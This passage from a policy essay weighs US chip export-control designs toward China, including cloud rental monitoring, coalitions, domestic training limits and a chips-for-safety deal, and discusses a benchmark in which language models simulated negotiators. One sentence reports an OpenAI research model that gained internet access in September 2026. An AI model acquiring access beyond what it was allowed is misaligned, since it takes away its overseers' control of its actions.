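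Under siliconranch's plan to rent out compute but sell no chips, cloud operators would have to spot dangerous jobs. They could do some of this without reading a customer's data, because they know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. It would take more than ten years on about 760 H200s, the number at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. An operator could therefore ignore most customers and question a few large ones. It would still miss customers who split a job among several operators, and small but dangerous jobs, such as stripping the safeguards from a finished model.

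Chatham House would combine customer checks in the cloud with compute thresholds for training and limits on who may run which queries on a finished model. A developer would find it much harder to get around all three than any one of them. Allied countries would need the same rules, or customers would exploit the differences.

US policy is moving the other way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips, and the November rule restricts it. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but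 China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

The same rule could still become siliconranch's plan with little redrafting. It requires a licence and provides for case-by-case review, so BIS could approve large rentals on condition that the operator reports long jobs and cuts off customers who disguise them. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the success of any cloud control will depend on its scope, how robust its technical enforcement is, and how Washington defines an export when the product is a service.

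A Chinese company that can rent Nvidia chips has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, so renting should slow China's move to domestic chips. But Beijing would have to let Chinese AI run on machines that a foreign government can switch off, and the June order against Anthropic gave it a reason not to.

### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia wants to keep selling China chips that are a generation or so behind the best. Jensen Huang said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. Two days earlier he had told House committees that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale and standards, according to EconoTimes'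 *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this to America's "mistake" with 5G mobile networks. The January 2026 rule on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), roughly enacts the policy Nvidia wants.

China's dependence on American chips could in principle help safety. A developer that has written its software for Nvidia chips needs time to switch to another maker's, so the US government could threaten to stop sales unless Chinese companies adopted safer practices. Nvidia doesn't propose this, and the threat would weaken with use because customers who expect to lose a supplier look for another. Chinese companies have already been through several cut-offs.

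Beijing has also obstructed sales that Washington had approved, which shows that it will accept slower AI development to avoid dependence. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia reported that H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling as many chips as its licences allowed. Phenomenal World connects the anger at Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction to the opium trade, which China legalised under the threat of British gunships in the nineteenth century.

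Huang's comparison with 5G is weak for now. Huawei won 5G contracts abroad with equipment it could make in large quantities, but it can't yet make enough AI chips for its customers at home. Huang may still be right about the 2030s.

Selling older chips is the worst of the six designs for slowing dangerous development. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and make enforcement harder. Once some H200s are legal in Shenzhen, an investigator who finds one there has to work out whether it was licensed.

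### Restricting the machines more than the chips

The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued for selling China chips while withholding the equipment to make them. Withholding chips reduces China's compute this year, while withholding equipment such as lithography machines reduces how many chips its factories can make in the following years.

If Washington lifted the chip limits and China bought as many Nvidia chips as it did before the controls, the US lead in AI would shrink by perhaps two to four months. In return, Huawei would have to compete for its customers, SMIC would still lack the best chipmaking machines, and China would probably need American chips for longer. This is a good trade for someone who expects dangerous AI in 2038, but not for someone who expects it in 2028.

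Selling China chips while refusing it the means to make them would ease the rivalry less than supporters of the approach might hope. It is an obvious way to keep China dependent, so Beijing would probably treat the chips as it has treated the H200. Chinese developers would then be almost as short of compute as under a ban, though Beijing would be responsible for more of the shortage.

Equipment controls also need Dutch and Japanese support, which the MATCH Act is meant to secure. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei called that bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act a good first step. He wants to deny China both chips and chipmaking equipment, so he doesn't see one control as a substitute for the other.

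### A coalition that countries can join

Amodei's June essay describes a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. It would also coordinate safety testing, spread the economic benefits of AI and organise a common defence. Democracies would join first, followed by other countries willing to meet its standards. He wrote that, ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

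Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had proposed something similar, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to a country unless an international agency had found that the country complied with safeguards for frontier AI. Belfield thinks this could be easier to police than nuclear trade, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

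China could in principle meet Belfield's conditions for joining, which concern how a country regulates frontier AI. Amodei's members must also reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties, which the Chinese government could not do without changing how it rules. For China, his coalition would therefore be much the same as containment, but it might improve safety in India or the Gulf states, and it could put pressure on what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated.

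Amodei also wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A government that believed this and expected to remain outside the coalition would have strong reasons to spend whatever it took to build its own supply chain, or to use force before the gap grew.

Belfield concedes that his scheme would encourage smuggling, create resentment among countries left out, and might look hostile to China. He replies that the current controls already give the same incentive to evade them, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to loosen them. This reply defends his own version well but does little to defend Amodei's.

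The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the rule's three tiers of countries to first class, coach and no ticket. Companies in the middle tier could import more chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards, so the rule rewarded loyalty and security more than safe AI development. The US government then abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply. Other countries will hesitate to build their AI policy around a coalition if the next president could abandon it just as quickly.

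### Limits that bind American developers

Belfield also proposes rules for domestic developers. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval. They would also report how they use their largest data centres, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed independent tests. The government could enforce these rules by preventing a company that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

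American export law can't do this. It covers shipments abroad and foreigners' access to technology, so an American company needs no export licence to fill a data centre in Virginia with chips. Congress would have to pass a new law, as it would to require the testing Amodei proposes.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States doesn't need to wait for China, because China already regulates AI. Any public-facing service there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before deployment, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. This fairly answers the claim that Chinese developers face no rules. But a filing requirement for public services doesn't cover what developers do internally, so a rule like this would not have applied to the OpenAI system that gained internet access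 in September 2026, which was a research model.

Limits on American developers could accompany any of the other designs. They would also improve Washington's bargaining position, since Beijing is unlikely to restrict its own developers while American ones face no limit.

### Trading chip access for limits on training

The most ambitious design would use the controls as a bargaining chip. Belfield's agreement comes closest to a worked-out version, although he thought an international agency would more likely start without China. A direct exchange between the two governments might have these terms, with invented numbers:

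- Washington licenses 400,000 H200s for China in four quarterly deliveries, and more each year while the deal lasts.
- Beijing forbids training runs above 10^27 operations unless the developer gives notice and passes an agreed safety test.
- Washington imposes the same limit on American developers.
- Both governments keep registers of large data centres and admit each other's inspectors.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Belfield would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each transfer in a registry, which he thinks could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The registry would cover only chips sold after it began, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that is roughly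 a million H100s, enough to complete three or four training runs of 10^27 operations each at the same time in 100 days. The estimate is rough because the trade statistics behind part of it mix AI servers with ordinary ones, and because newer chips use more power but do more work. Still, an agreement that missed a stock even half that size would be nearly worthless. The United States would probably have to offer an amnesty, since owners of smuggled chips would hardly register them if they could be prosecuted. Beijing would also have to open Huawei's production records.

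The inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. Reports from the chips would help only if each government trusted the other's suppliers, so inspectors would also need access to the sites. Chinese inspectors would need the same access in the United States, which many members of Congress would find hard to accept.

Negotiators would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a limit of 10^27 operations would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two to keep that capability out of reach. Each reduction would forbid smaller runs, which are easier to hide. A limit based on what models can do would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to test the models, including secret ones.

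The exchange is also hard to reverse. If China broke the limit, the United States could cancel the next delivery, but it could not remove the chips already in Chinese data centres, which would keep working for years. With the first 100,000 chips, a developer would need about 290 days for a run of 10^27 operations. With all 400,000, it would need about 72 days, and the two governments might take longer than that to agree that a violation had occurred.

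Belfield answers that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country whose supply stops will soon fall behind. This is a good argument about competition, since a Chinese company that wants to match its rivals must keep buying. It is much less reassuring about safety, because better algorithms let even an ageing stock of chips train more capable models every year. At the sixfold rate, 100,000 chips that need 290 days to train a given model today would need 48 days to train an equally capable one a year from now.

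Technology could in theory make deliveries reversible. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital permit and slow down or stop without one. Beijing would almost certainly refuse them after its complaint about suspected back doors in the H20. Limiting how fast the chips can exchange data would be less intrusive and would make them hard to combine into a large training cluster. But DeepSeek trained a strong model on H800s, which had such a limit. Belfield also describes multiparty control, in which a large run can start only after every party has approved it. This would be the fairest option if it applied in both countries, but neither government is close to giving the other a veto over its AI.

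Washington could instead offer rented compute as part of the deal. If most of the 400,000 chips stayed in Malaysia, say, the operator could suspend Chinese customers on the day inspectors found a breach. The customers would keep any models they had already trained, and Beijing would run the risk of Washington cutting off their access without good reason. Even so, rented compute seems better than delivered chips for a first agreement between governments that distrust each other.

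American inspectors would also learn where China's data centres are and how much computing they can do. Beijing couldn't take that information back, and it would be valuable to the United States in a war. Both sides would therefore want to start small. The benefits would also have to continue indefinitely, since Beijing would have less reason to comply after a final delivery.

The biggest difficulty may be finding something that Beijing wants. It is unlikely to accept burdensome limits in return for H200s when it has held up hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines would be more tempting, but selling them would weaken the controls much more. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which many safety supporters like, would also make this kind of safety deal harder by barring the administration from offering Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. If Chatham House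 is right that AI progress depends less and less on hardware, waiting has a drawback too, because the US will get fewer concessions each year in return for access to its chips.

### What simulated negotiators did

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether language models could simulate how governments and companies respond to policy. In one case study, two Chinese-made models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, played 13 actors negotiating over the October 2022 chip controls. The actors included the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI developers, TSMC and the European Union. Each actor had a profile, based on its public record, that listed its goals and the concessions it would refuse.

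The actors first tried to persuade each other for ten rounds, but almost none changed position. Companies on both sides wanted looser limits. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they supported its drive for self-reliance.

The researchers then let the actors propose joint projects. Over six rounds, the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. They backed competing plans instead, such as an Arizona chip factory closed to China and a $50 billion Chinese chip fund. When the researchers required each actor to include a partner from the rival side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. Some agreed on a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and trade freely, and others exchanged compute for safety commitments. None offered access to the most advanced chips.

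Le and colleagues call the difference between the two results "a property of the instruction". The models did more of what the researchers told them to do. Nobody can give Washington and Beijing such an instruction, so the results don't show that the two governments could reach a deal if something forced them to talk.

There are other reasons to give the result little weight as evidence about governments. Both models were trained on text written up to about 2024, so their training data probably included accounts of the real response to the 2022 rule and published proposals for deals like the ones they made. The profiles came from public records, which reveal little about what governments would accept in private. The simulated officials also didn't have to get an agreement through Congress or live with the consequences if the other side cheated.

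The benchmark's test results are another reason for caution. When judging whether a policy would help or harm an actor, a single model that saw all the information scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate models playing individual actors scored 0.65. Letting the separate models talk for three rounds raised their score only to 0.70. The researchers did not score the chip coalitions against real events. The simulation is more useful for finding possible deals than for predicting whether anyone would sign them.
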